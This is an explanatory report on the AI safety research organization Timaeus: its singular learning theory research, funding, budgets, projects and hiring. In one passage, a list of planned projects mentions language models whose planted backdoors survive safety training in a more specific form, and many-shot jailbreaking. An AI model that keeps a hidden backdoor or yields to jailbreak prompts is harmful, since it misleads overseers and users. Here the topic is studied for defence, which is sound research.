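Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also used the free energy formula as an explanation, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed list. Each problem has a hidden vector t, and the input gives pairs (x, y) in which y is roughly the product of t and x. The transformer must predict y for a new x. One good method is ridge regression, which estimates t from the pairs and works whether or not t is on the list. For problems on the list, it is better to memorize the list and average its vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs.

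The transformers memorized when the list had few problems and learned something close to ridge regression when it had many. With an intermediate number, they first learned ridge regression and then switched to memorization. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorization has the lower loss on the training problems but the higher λ, so by the free energy formula it should replace ridge regression only after enough training data. Their LLC estimates supported the explanation, and the complexity of memorizing rose with the length of the list. The switch to memorization is uncomfortable for alignment because further training destroyed the solution that generalized better.

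### A theorem about compression

Urdshals and colleagues started from a theorem and derived an experiment from it. They wanted to know how far a network can be compressed before it stops working, partly because a smaller file is easier to steal. Their theorem is about sending data as a coded message in two parts. The sender first describes a probability distribution chosen from a model that the receiver also has, then sends the data in a code based on that distribution. The theorem states that some code of this kind costs only

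λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

more than the ideal code, plus a term that stays bounded as the number of samples n grows.

The proof starts by covering the model with a finite grid, so that every distribution is within ε of a grid point. Each grid point gets a code, which is shorter when a larger volume of weights comes within ε of the point. By Watanabe's volume law, the code for a point near the true distribution has length about λ log(1/ε). A coarse grid lengthens the second part of the message, which encodes the data, because the chosen distribution fits the data less well. A very fine grid lengthens the first part, which encodes the grid point, for no benefit, because n samples are too few to distinguish distributions much closer than 1/n. Setting ε proportional to 1/n gives the grid point a code of length about λ log n.

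The proof assumes that the samples are independent and that the model contains the true distribution, but neither assumption holds for natural language. Urdshals and colleagues address the first problem by treating each long chunk of text as a single sample, which is reasonable for pretraining but not for what a model does after fine-tuning.

By a less formal argument, if a model has d weights and rounding may raise the loss by at most ε, each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. Networks with a higher LLC should therefore tolerate less rounding. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of allowed values per weight that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number rose linearly with the LLC, with R² of at least 0.98.

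That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities generally rise during training, so a plot against the number of training steps looks similar. The formula also can't be taken literally. With an LLC of 300, 6.9 billion weights and ε = 0.5, it gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight, far too few for any rounding scheme. Either the estimates are much too low or the constants the formula omits are important. The experiment does show that the LLC and resistance to rounding rise together, which is a useful independent check on the estimator at a model size where nobody knows the true values. Results for other kinds of compression were less clear. When the researchers removed whole attention heads, the curves were too rugged to compare with the LLC.

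### Spectroscopy

The next step was to change the data slightly and measure how each part of a network responds. This response is the **susceptibility**, and a short calculation shows why it is cheap enough to measure many times. Let φ(w) be a measurement on one attention head, such as the rise in loss when only that head's weights change. Now give a little extra weight h to one example, in which token y follows context x. If ℓ is the loss on that example, the overall loss changes from L to L + h(ℓ − L). Holding φ fixed and differentiating its average with respect to h gives −nβ times a covariance. Dividing by nβ leaves

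χ = −Cov(φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)).

The covariance uses only samples from the original distribution, so researchers can run the sampler once and calculate the response to many changes in the data without retraining the network.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, did this for 780,000 pieces of text and the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million weights. Each piece of text gave a list of numbers, one per attention head. They linked texts with similar lists into a network and found 510 clusters, which are groups with many links inside and few to the outside. The asterisk, for example, is in one set of clusters when it means multiplication and in another when it marks italics. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject.

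Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters reflect anything real by comparing them with features from sparse autoencoders, a widely used interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature. This is moderate evidence that the clusters reflect something real, since the features came from a larger Pythia model with 70 million weights and the two methods divide up text differently. The clusters also persisted when they recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But when they searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. A larger model should recognize more patterns, so noise in the sampling may be one reason for the lower counts.

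Gordon and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation of why clusters should form. The true probabilities of each next token after each context form an enormous matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits this matrix into separate patterns, or modes. The paper proves that each list of susceptibilities is a weighted sum of the network's responses to pairs of modes, minus a constant, with weights that depend only on the data. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their weights are similar, so their susceptibilities are too. Nobody knows the full matrix for natural language, so nobody can calculate its modes, and it is still a hypothesis that a given cluster reflects a given mode.

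### Patterning

Patterning runs the same calculation backwards. Let dh be a small change in the weights given to training examples, and dμ the resulting change in a set of measurements on the network. Then dμ = χ dh, where χ is now a matrix of susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, choose the change they want in the network and solve for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when χ isn't square. It gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target. If the target is at right angles to every response the data can produce, no reweighting will achieve it.

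Their main test used small transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting each kind of bracket. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that only counts gets them all wrong.

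Among solutions with equal loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ, so Wang and Murfet set out to raise the λ of the unwanted rule. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 strings in 30 existing models and looked for strings that affected the two rules differently. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end stood out. They replaced about 18% of the training data with such strings, which should make the nesting rule more complex, and trained 100 new models. Models trained on the original data had averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings. The new models averaged 0.4%, and all 100 had learned to count.

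Steering models towards correct nesting was harder. Wang and Murfet added strings meant to raise the λ of the counting rule, but λ fell for both rules, and fell further for nesting. The models did shift towards nesting, with average accuracy rising to about 50%, but not in the way Wang and Murfet had planned. They suggest that the equation may have failed because it holds only for very small changes in the data, and theirs were large. The full success was therefore in making models learn the cruder rule, whereas an alignment researcher would usually want them to learn the correct one.

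The amount of computation required is another obstacle. In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet gave less weight to repeated patterns in the text used to train a 3-million-parameter language model, which almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Calculating the susceptibilities for this took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. They expect the ratio to fall in larger models, since training computation grows faster than measurement computation. In January 2026 they still described uses in alignment as prospective.

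### Proofs, statistics and programming

The table separates the three kinds of work in each project.

| Work | Proofs | Statistics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC estimation (Lau and colleagues) | Free energy formula; exact values for linear networks | Choosing β and γ; checking that a run has settled | Running the sampler on large models |
| Training stages (Hoogland and colleagues) | Uses existing theorems | Smoothing the LLC curve and finding plateaus | Training two transformers and measuring checkpoints |
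| Attention heads (Wang and colleagues) | Extending the definition of the LLC to parts of a network | Grouping curves by shape | Sampling one head at a time; switching heads off |
| Memorization (Carroll and colleagues) | Applying the free energy formula to competing solutions | Principal component analysis of training runs | Training transformers on different lists of problems |
| Compression (Urdshals and colleagues) | The two-part code theorem | Fitting compressibility against the LLC | Rounding and pruning models with up to 6.9 billion weights |
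| Spectroscopy (Gordon and colleagues) | Splitting susceptibilities into modes | Estimating covariances; clustering | Processing 780,000 pieces of text |
| Patterning (Wang and Murfet) | Deriving and solving the equation for dh | Choosing which strings to add | Retraining hundreds of models |

Substantial new proofs are a small part of most of these papers. The clearest exception is the compression paper, which lists each person's contribution. Edmund Lau developed the theory, and Einar Urdshals implemented, ran and analysed the compression experiments. Stan van Wingerden managed the computing and ran the first searches for good sampler settings, and Jesse Hoogland helped with the code and analysis. Murfet led the project and contributed to both the theory and the analysis. A mathematician could specialize in theory here, but only alongside colleagues who could turn theorems into measurements.

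Timaeus also planned work closer to pure mathematics. For 2025 it announced a series of papers on classes of models simple enough for exact results, including a smooth version of Turing machines. It hoped to infer features of a program, such as loops and error correction, from the geometry of its loss.

### Criticism of the theory

In 2023, readers had doubted that real phase transitions occur outside toy models, and by February 2024 Timaeus had narrowed its claim. It reported transitions in the toy model of superposition that appeared to fit the mathematical definition. The changes in the two small transformers were also consistent with Bayesian transitions, but weren't necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages", a term from developmental biology. Its approach no longer required all structure to form through transitions, only enough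 of the important structure for the approach to be useful.

This is a much weaker claim, since almost any uneven curve levels off somewhere. It has substance because the LLC's plateaus match changes that researchers measured independently, but that evidence comes from very small models. In the Pythia models with more than 70 million weights, Urdshals and colleagues found that the LLC rose smoothly during training, with no obvious stages. They started measuring at step 2,000, so they could have missed earlier stages, and stages in single heads might not show up in a total for the whole network. So far, there is good evidence for stages in models with 3 million weights, but very little in models with a billion.

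Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, doubted that elegant approximations explain much. Timaeus accepted a version of this worry in its review of 2024, writing that correct predictions about toy models weren't enough to make a difference, and it responded by scaling up its methods. Later results support Gleave on one point, because the approximations give poor absolute values. The Pythia estimates are implausibly low, and the equation for patterning failed in one direction. But the results also show that rough estimates can be informative. The order of the LLC values was enough to pick out a head specialized in code, and measured susceptibilities were enough to change the rule that 100 models learned. The doubt matters most for the largest commercial models, and by January 2026 nobody had shown that susceptibilities work on them.

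Joar Skalse objected that saying a network prefers functions with a low λ only restates its preferences, and doesn't explain why those functions tend to work on new data. Lau and colleagues, who answered him with their lookup-table example, agree that explaining generalization this way would be tautological. Skalse would have an answer if a low λ coincided with simplicity in the ordinary sense for neural networks, but nobody has proved that it does.

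Several later findings suggest that the two often go together. Heads with a low LLC followed rules that a person would call simple, and ridge regression had a lower LLC than memorizing a long list. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC and raised accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most of these runs, so it didn't distinguish between the settings. These are correlations in a handful of systems, and the compression theorem doesn't explain them, because its code gives short descriptions to whatever occupies a large volume of weights and takes those volumes as given.

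The bracket experiment is harder to dismiss as a restatement. Wang and Murfet used measurements on existing models to predict how a change in the data would affect which rule new models tended to follow, and for the counting rule the prediction was right in all 100 cases. The result also supports the assumption that SGD favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, which they call a hypothesis, not a theorem. But they had to know both rules in advance and have trained models that followed each one, while Skalse's question is about networks whose possible rules nobody has listed.

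## Where the money came from

Timaeus ran on grants and donations, mostly from two sources. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave mainly through grant rounds run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Good Ventures, a private foundation, gave on the advice of Open Philanthropy, a large US funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

| Date | Source | Amount | Legal recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
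| August 2023 | Manifund | $144,650 | Ashgro |
| Second half of 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 | Ashgro |
| By mid-2024 | Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF | about $200,000, for a running total of about $800,000 | unclear |
| 2024 | Manifund | $80,680 of $670,000 sought | unclear |
| Second half of 2024 | SFF | $343,000 | Ashgro |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Timaeus Research |
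| 2025 | SFF | $276,000, of which $206,000 was conditional | Timaeus Research Inc. |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2 million, according to Manifund alone | unclear |
| By 2025 | UK AISI | unknown | unclear |

Excluding the conditional pledge, the unconfirmed $2 million, and the UK AISI money, the grants total about $2.85 million. Tallinn and Good Ventures account for about 85% of that, so jobs at Timaeus depended heavily on two donors.

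### The grants in detail

When the founders asked for money on Manifund in 2023, they had applied to SFF and Lightspeed but had no other funding. Manifund (2026) lists a first payment of $143,000 in August 2023 from its regrantors, people who are given a budget by Manifund and decide for themselves which grants to make. Tax-filing data in Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* give $144,650. The difference may be small donations from other users, since Manifund's total for 2023, $599,700, is consistent only with the higher figure.

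Later that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $426,000 for Timaeus and listed another $29,400 from Tallinn through Lightspeed. Together these make up the $455,000 that Manifund reports. Some money for the same research did not go through Timaeus. SFF gave $20,000 to the organizers of the June summit, and Lightspeed recommended $50,900 for a project listed as "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", presumably Liam Carroll's.

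Timaeus had raised $800,000 since October 2023 by mid-2024, according to *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the page for its second Manifund request. The donors were Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). Subtracting the 2023 grants leaves about $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF together.

The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) confirms that the $343,000 belongs to SFF's next round. That sum includes $40,000 that SFF had already awarded as an advance, which it calls a speculation grant. In the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), only $70,000 of the $276,000 for Timaeus was an advance. The rest was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too. SFF mentions matching rates from 50 cents to three dollars for each outside dollar,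 so Timaeus could have needed from about $69,000 to $412,000 in other donations to receive the full $206,000.

Sources disagree most about Open Philanthropy's grants. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000 in January 2025, for operating expenses, and Open Philanthropy published the same figure. Manifund instead describes two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. Most likely, Manifund's $1.5 million is the January pair, rounded down and counted as one grant, and the $2 million came later in the year. In February 2025 Timaeus put its funding for the year at around $2.5 million, which would be odd if it already had $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy alone. But the funder's own record shows only the $1,557,000.

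The January grants and SFF's $343,000 total $1.9 million, leaving about $600,000 of the $2.5 million unaccounted for. UK AISI may have supplied part of the rest. It was already a partner on two projects, and Hoogland later named it as a funder without giving an amount.

### How the funders decided

Few grantmakers could have checked the mathematics, but this mattered less under SFF's method than it would have in a simple vote. SFF asks a panel of recommenders to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization. An algorithm then lets them take turns allocating money according to those estimates. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers, while Tallinn decides how far to defer to each of them. SFF says the system favours applications that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone moderately likes.

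In 2024 the whole $343,000 came from SFF's main panel of six. A year later the main panel recommended only $80,000 for Timaeus, and another $195,000 came from a panel of three SFF had set up for applications concerned with freedom. The main panel may have thought extra money mattered less after Open Philanthropy's grants, though its membership had also changed. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) still suggested another $100,000 for Timaeus if the round had been $5 million larger, and $450,000 if $15 million larger.

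On Manifund, Adam Gleave supported the 2024 request despite some scepticism about the theory. Gleave hadn't evaluated the research in depth and didn't understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach could work. Gleave's case for the grant was that Timaeus had quickly built a strong team and would probably notice a dead end and change direction. The endorsement is therefore good evidence of the team's ability, but only weak support for the theory. Gleave also disclosed two conflicts of interest, as an informal adviser to Timaeus and as head of the organization whose co-working space Hoogland used. Manifund accepts such conflicts if people declare them.

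### Ashgro, the legal employer

SFF paid its 2023 and 2024 grants for Timaeus to Ashgro Inc., a Delaware charity that serves as a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects. Many foundations and donor-advised funds give only to registered public charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive. A fiscal sponsor lets a project receive these grants under the sponsor's own charitable status.

Ashgro's *FAQs* describe the usual arrangement, known as Model A. The project legally becomes part of Ashgro, which employs the project lead and typically keeps 5% to 10% of the project's income. Under this model, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, the project's assets and debts are the sponsor's, and its employees and contractors work for the sponsor. A mathematician who joined Timaeus in its first year would therefore legally have worked for Ashgro.

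Ashgro's sponsorship spared Timaeus's small team a lot of administration, because Ashgro handles accounting, expenses and human resources as well as grants. It also made Timaeus dependent on Ashgro's legal standing. In January 2025, Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro* showed Ashgro's California charity registration as delinquent, a status that bars a charity from operating or raising money there.

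Sponsorship makes Timaeus's finances harder to follow, because the tax return covers all of Ashgro. The 2023 return shows revenue of about $2.1 million, and Timaeus appears only in a list of other programs. Cause IQ lists a $455,000 grant to Ashgro from Founders Pledge, another charity. The amount matches the SFF and Lightspeed money for Timaeus, so Founders Pledge probably passed it on on Tallinn's behalf.

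Timaeus seems to have become a separate charity around the end of 2024. SFF still listed Ashgro as the recipient in its 2024 round, but Good Ventures listed Timaeus Research in January 2025, and SFF listed Timaeus Research Inc. in its 2025 round. Grantable's data add slight evidence for this, since they show four payments to Ashgro in 2024 from the charity behind Manifund, none of them for Timaeus. The $80,680 either went to the new charity or belongs in a later filing.

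### The 2024 budget and the length of the runway

In its second Manifund request, which is the clearest evidence of what the work cost, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to cover eight months.

| Budget line | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and research assistants (3.4 FTE) | $355,000 | 53% |
| Core team and support staff (1.8 FTE) | $145,000 | 22% |
| Fiscal sponsorship and buffer | $85,000 | 13% |
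| Computing | $55,000 | 8% |
| Travel and research retreats | $30,000 | 4% |

Dividing $355,000 by 3.4 and scaling from eight months to twelve gives about $157,000 per researcher per year. The same calculation for the core team gives about $121,000. These averages shouldn't be read as salaries, because the research line mixes junior and senior people and may include payroll taxes and benefits.

Computing was a small share of the budget, even though Timaeus planned to work on models with billions of parameters. The budget also left little room for unexpected expenses. Ashgro's usual fee on $670,000 would be between $33,500 and $67,000, leaving a buffer of $18,000 to $51,500. Spending would average about $84,000 a month, so the buffer would have covered less than three weeks.

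In the middle of 2024, Timaeus had enough money to last until 1 January 2025, so anyone who joined then could count on only about six months' pay from money already raised. Timaeus didn't give contract lengths in the request, and an employer can offer a permanent job without having years of salary in the bank. Even if the request were fully funded, Timaeus expected its runway to extend only to about a year.

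The request raised 12% of its target, enough for less than one month of planned spending. SFF's $343,000 was enough for about four months at that rate. Open Philanthropy's award came in January 2025, the month the earlier money was due to run out. Someone considering in autumn 2024 whether to leave a university post for Timaeus would have had to decide before that award.

The larger grants of 2025 paid for growth more than for long-term security. In the 2024 budget, each staff member cost about $193,000 a year, including computing and overheads. In February 2025 Timaeus was aiming for a team of 12, which would cost $2.3 million a year at that rate. The $2.5 million it had would last about 13 months.

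### What happened to the planned projects

The 2024 request proposed four projects, all applying the LLC to practical safety problems:

- One would study why safety training can hide a bad behaviour instead of removing it. Researchers had found that training a language model against a planted backdoor, a harmful response to a particular trigger, could teach it a more specific backdoor.
- Another would try to detect backdoors by measuring how the LLC changes between slightly different sets of inputs.
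- A project on many-shot jailbreaking would examine how a model's way of computing changes over a very long prompt, since users can break a model's safety rules by filling the prompt with examples.
- The last would build a test that looks at how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right.

In his August 2026 close-out, Hoogland told donors that Timaeus hadn't tried to complete all four projects, because the money fell short and research priorities changed. It never started the jailbreaking project, though it later studied related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*. It didn't build a backdoor detector, but someone outside Timaeus succeeded with a closely related method. The work on safety training changed but continued, first through the position paper *You Are What You Eat* and then through patterning.

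Timaeus focused first on the fourth project, in partnership with UK AISI. The aim was to use the LLC to distinguish a model that had memorized a benchmark from one that could solve new problems of the same kind. Timaeus expected to finish by the end of March 2025 but never published the work, because other researchers had taken up some of the project's main ideas. Some of what remained went into the compression paper, which UK AISI funded.

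Lack of money can explain only part of this. The jailbreaking project was the only one of the four that already had some funding when Timaeus made the request, yet it was the only one Timaeus never began. The $589,000 shortfall was also much smaller than the grant Timaeus received from Open Philanthropy a few months later, so it could probably have paid for all four projects in 2025 if it had still wanted to do them. The shortage seems to have set the order of work in late 2024, and changing priorities had more influence after that.

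### Manifund's claim of a 53-fold return

After the merger, Manifund estimated what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Coefficient Giving had granted Resolution $160 million. Manifund credited 20% of this, or $32 million, to Timaeus, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting program had spent in total.

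Manifund describes the 20% share as conservative. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund thought Geoffrey Irving, who came from UK AISI, might deserve much of the credit. The return is directly proportional to the share chosen.

| Share of the grant credited to Timaeus | Return on 2023 donations | Value of the regrantors' $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 133 times | $19.1 million |
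| 20% | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| 10% | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| 2.2% | 6 times | $0.8 million |

The 50% row is based on the makeup of the founding team. The 2.2% row is based on what Timaeus could raise by itself, using Manifund's figure of $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025. The two rows differ because of the merger and Coefficient Giving's willingness to spend far more in 2026. Timaeus contributed to the merger, but it's hard to credit its 2023 donors with a funder's larger budget. A share of 20% is possible, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer it to 10%. Below about 14%, the regrantors' stake would no longer cover the program's $5.2 million.

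Manifund also assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself to investors every year. This makes the amounts raised in different years comparable but ignores dilution. If new shares made up 20% of the company after each yearly round, the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds would have reduced the first investors' stake to 51% (0.8³) of its original size. Their return would then be about 27 times their investment, even with the 20% credit.

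The higher valuation reflects one funder's decision to spend more, whereas a startup's would reflect the profits investors expect. It therefore measures confidence in the research, not results. Manifund also has an interest in how the valuation is interpreted, since it used the case to argue for its regranting program.

Hoogland made the narrower claim that the first grant let the research start months earlier. This is easier to believe, because Timaeus might well have existed without Manifund's money. SFF already had an application from the founders and approved a grant three times as large later the same year.

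## Staff, headcount and hiring rounds from 2023 to 2026

Timaeus grew from four people at its founding to about twenty in April 2026, as its grants grew. Staff costs made up three-quarters of its 2024 budget. Most of the jobs it advertised were for people who could program and run experiments on neural networks. It first advertised a post centred on proofs in April 2026, two months before the merger.

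### How the team grew

| Date | Size | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4 people | The founding team, by Timaeus's later count |
| February 2024 | 6 people | Three core team members, two research assistants and a research lead |
| Mid-2024 | 6.5 FTE | The whole team, in full-time equivalents |
| February 2025 | 8 people | The whole team, with up to 12 expected soon |
| May 2025 | 14 people | The research team |
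| April 2026 | About 20 people | The whole team |

These figures count staff in different ways. In its February 2024 update, Timaeus counted individuals and named the two assistants, George Wang and Zach Furman. A few months later, its second Manifund request used full-time equivalents (FTE), which count two half-time people as one. By then, two researchers had second affiliations: Liam Carroll at the Gradient Institute, an independent research nonprofit in Sydney, and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts in David Krueger's AI safety lab. The 6.5 FTE therefore represented at least seven people.

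Timaeus's team hardly grew in the second half of 2024. In July it advertised for two more full-time assistants, who would have brought it to 8.5 FTE, but the following February it reported a team of eight. Timaeus may not have had the money to fill both posts, because its Manifund request had included $160,000 for two extra assistants and more computing but raised only half that amount in total. Someone may also have left, or the later count may have omitted some part-timers.

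Timaeus began growing again in 2025. In February it had four vacancies, which would take it from eight staff to the planned 12. By late May, its advertisement for a *Director of Operations*, who would run administration and finance, gave the size of the research team alone as 14. One of the extra people was Murfet, who had moved from the university. Others may have been contractors, since the new director's duties included contractor agreements and payments.

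Timaeus gave the figure of about twenty in its spring 2026 hiring announcement. It offered new researchers either employment or a contract, so the twenty probably included both employees and contractors, but it gave no breakdown. At the 2024 cost of $193,000 per full-time person, twenty full-time people would cost nearly $3.9 million a year, far more than the $2.5 million Timaeus had for 2025. Unless many of the twenty worked part-time, Timaeus had raised considerably more by spring 2026. This makes the $2 million grant that only Manifund reports somewhat more plausible.

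### What the staff had studied

As many of the founders had a background in physics as in mathematics, and only Murfet already had a career as a research mathematician. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden both have master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam, according to Timaeus's launch announcement. Hoogland had co-founded a health-technology startup before training in AI safety under Evan Hubinger, who later advised Timaeus and helped lead its first grant. Van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who handled strategy and outreach, was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics.

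As the team grew, the founders' jobs became more specialized. Van Wingerden first ran operations and finances, but was Director of Engineering by August 2025. Timaeus had advertised for a new operations director that May, presumably to allow this change. Hoogland stayed involved in the science, leading several research projects while also working on outreach and operations, according to the MATS mentor profile *Jesse Hoogland*.

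Papers from January 2026 identify more of the staff. Andrew Gordon, Garrett Baker, George Wang, William Snell, van Wingerden and Murfet, all at Timaeus, wrote one of them. Three other staff members, Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and David Quarel, shared first authorship of another, which has a much larger theoretical component. With Hoogland, that makes ten people, about half the team Timaeus reported in April.

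The theoretical paper is an example of what a mathematician on the staff could work on. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended SLT to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of examples. They replaced the loss with regret, which measures how far a policy (a rule for choosing actions) falls short of the best possible one. They proved that the LLC of the regret governs how a generalized Bayesian learner spreads its probability over policies. Learning should therefore move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They then trained networks in a gridworld, a simple environment of squares, and found that regret fell in sharp steps while the LLC rose.

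It's harder to say how many of the staff were mathematicians in the strict sense of having a doctorate or a research career in mathematics. The 2026 papers list affiliations but not degrees. Murfet certainly was one. Carroll calls himself a mathematician on the Alignment Forum, though his Melbourne thesis was for a master's degree. Gietelink Oldenziel might also count, depending on the subject of his doctorate.

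In April 2026 Timaeus gave algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics, information theory, statistical physics, optimization theory and learning theory as examples of its researchers' backgrounds. One person can have several of these backgrounds, and Murfet could be the only algebraic geometer. Timaeus therefore probably had more than one strict mathematician by 2026, but they were most likely a minority of the twenty.

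This mixture fits the advice in *Developmental Interpretability*, MATS's description of the subject for prospective trainees. It recommends algebraic geometry and empirical processes, as well as dynamical systems, statistical and condensed matter physics, programming language theory, developmental biology and neuroscience, but requires none of them.

### Employees and collaborators

Many of the mathematicians around Timaeus held posts elsewhere. The EA Forum version of the launch announcement lists 13 collaborators, including Simon Pepin Lehalleur, a mathematician who was then a postdoctoral researcher in Amsterdam, and Calin Lazaroiu, a mathematical physicist with affiliations in Madrid and Bucharest. The list also includes Wei, the five doctoral students at Melbourne, and Tom Burns, a neuroscientist at Brown University. Counting all 13 as staff would more than quadruple the organization's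 size at launch and greatly overstate the share of mathematicians on its payroll.

Some collaborators later got jobs at Timaeus. Furman was an independent researcher on the October 2023 list of 13 collaborators and a Timaeus research assistant four months later. Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts, who were also on the list, had part-time or shared positions by mid-2024. Three of the 13 thus joined within about nine months, while the only open hiring round completed by then had brought in at least two people, Wang and Sai Niranjan. In Timaeus's first year, doing research with the group gave someone at least as good a chance of a job there as answering an advertisement.

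People also moved in the other direction. Farrugia-Roberts was at the University of Oxford by January 2026 but still contributed to the reinforcement learning paper.

### Vacancies and pay

| Round | Posts | Pay for a full-time year | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2023 | 1–4 research assistants | $35,000 ($17.50 an hour) | Contract until at least March 2024 |
| July 2024 | 2 research assistants | From $70,000 ($35 an hour) | Six-month contract, no benefits |
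| January 2025 | 1 research lead, 2 research scientists, 1 research engineer | $70,000–140,000 | Full-time, with benefits |
| May 2025 | 1 director of operations | $135,000–162,000 in Berkeley | Full-time, with benefits |
| August 2025 | 1 research engineer | $70,000–140,000 | Full-time, with benefits |
| January 2026 | Research scientists and engineers, number not stated | $100,000–200,000 ($50–100 an hour) | Contracts tied to grants of 6–12 months |
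| April 2026 | 3 research scientists, 1 research engineer, possibly a research lead | $80,000–200,000 | Employment or contract |

The hourly rates are converted to annual pay at 2,000 hours a year (50 weeks of 40 hours), the ratio implied by the pay in the 2023 call. This makes contractors look better off than they were. In January 2026 Timaeus said it had based its hourly rates on a salary range of $80,000 to $160,000, plus about 30% because contractors received no health insurance or paid leave. Employees in the previous year's rounds had five weeks of vacation plus public holidays. A contractor who took the same time off, about seven weeks, would bill 1,800 hours and earn $90,000 to $180,000, then have to pay for health insurance.

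The top pay figure in April 2026, $200,000, included a 25% bonus for working near one of the three hubs. Without the bonus it was $160,000, the same as the top of January's salary range. Maximum basic pay for researchers had therefore risen by about 14% since 2025, when the range was $70,000 to $140,000, and most of the increase to $200,000 depended on location. Contractors again received 30% extra in place of benefits.

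The operations director's starting pay in Berkeley was $135,000, close to the maximum Timaeus advertised for researchers in 2025. The researchers' range covered junior staff and cheaper locations, so the two figures are not fully comparable. The comparison still suggests that a mathematician who took a research post there was unlikely to be among its better-paid staff, at least at first.

### The 2023 call for assistants

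The first hiring round came before Timaeus announced its launch. *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* (2023) offered places in the six-month test of the research agenda, with Murfet, Wei and Hoogland as the principal researchers. Assistants could work on experiments with vision models, small language models or networks that play the board game Othello. They could also work on theoretical projects, such as studying phase transitions in deep linear networks or developing the geometry of program synthesis.

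The team mainly wanted people with software and machine learning skills. It leaned towards skilled experimentalists who knew no SLT over less experienced programmers who knew some, although it also encouraged talented theorists to apply. This made sense because the project could already draw on Murfet's students for mathematics. As a result, the first paid openings were mostly unsuited to algebraic geometers who couldn't program, even though the research program was built on algebraic geometry.

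Commenters argued over the pay. One wanted about $50 an hour because of the cost of living in Berkeley, and another noted that the minimum base salary for a comparable job at Google was $133,000, almost four times the offered pay. Hoogland replied that academia was the better comparison, because research assistants and doctoral students often earned about $35,000 and, like the new assistants, received training and mentorship. He expected most hires to live outside the United States, where the pay would buy more, and said the founders were paying themselves even less.

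A doctoral student earning about $40,000 wasn't convinced, because a doctorate at least ends with a credential that employers recognize around the world. This was a fair objection to an organization with no track record. The assistants could hope for publications and a longer job, and Wang, who was hired in this round, got both. He became first author of the paper on attention heads and was still at Timaeus more than two years later. One success can't show how the typical assistant fared, but it does show that an assistant could move into a permanent role, as promised.

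Another reader suggested hiring fewer people and paying them more. The budget was $70,000 for half a year, enough for four full-time assistants at $17.50 an hour or two at $35. In February 2024, Timaeus acknowledged that it paid well below the usual rates in AI safety and would eventually lose excellent researchers as a result. It offered $35 an hour in its next hiring round, so it seems to have come to agree with the reader.

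### From assistants to scientists

The July 2024 assistants would join groups of two to four researchers and run experiments on models with up to billions of parameters. Timaeus required strong Python programming and machine learning skills, at least at the level taught in ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers. A technical bachelor's degree was highly desirable but not essential. When asked which other courses would count, Timaeus answered that only the skills mattered.

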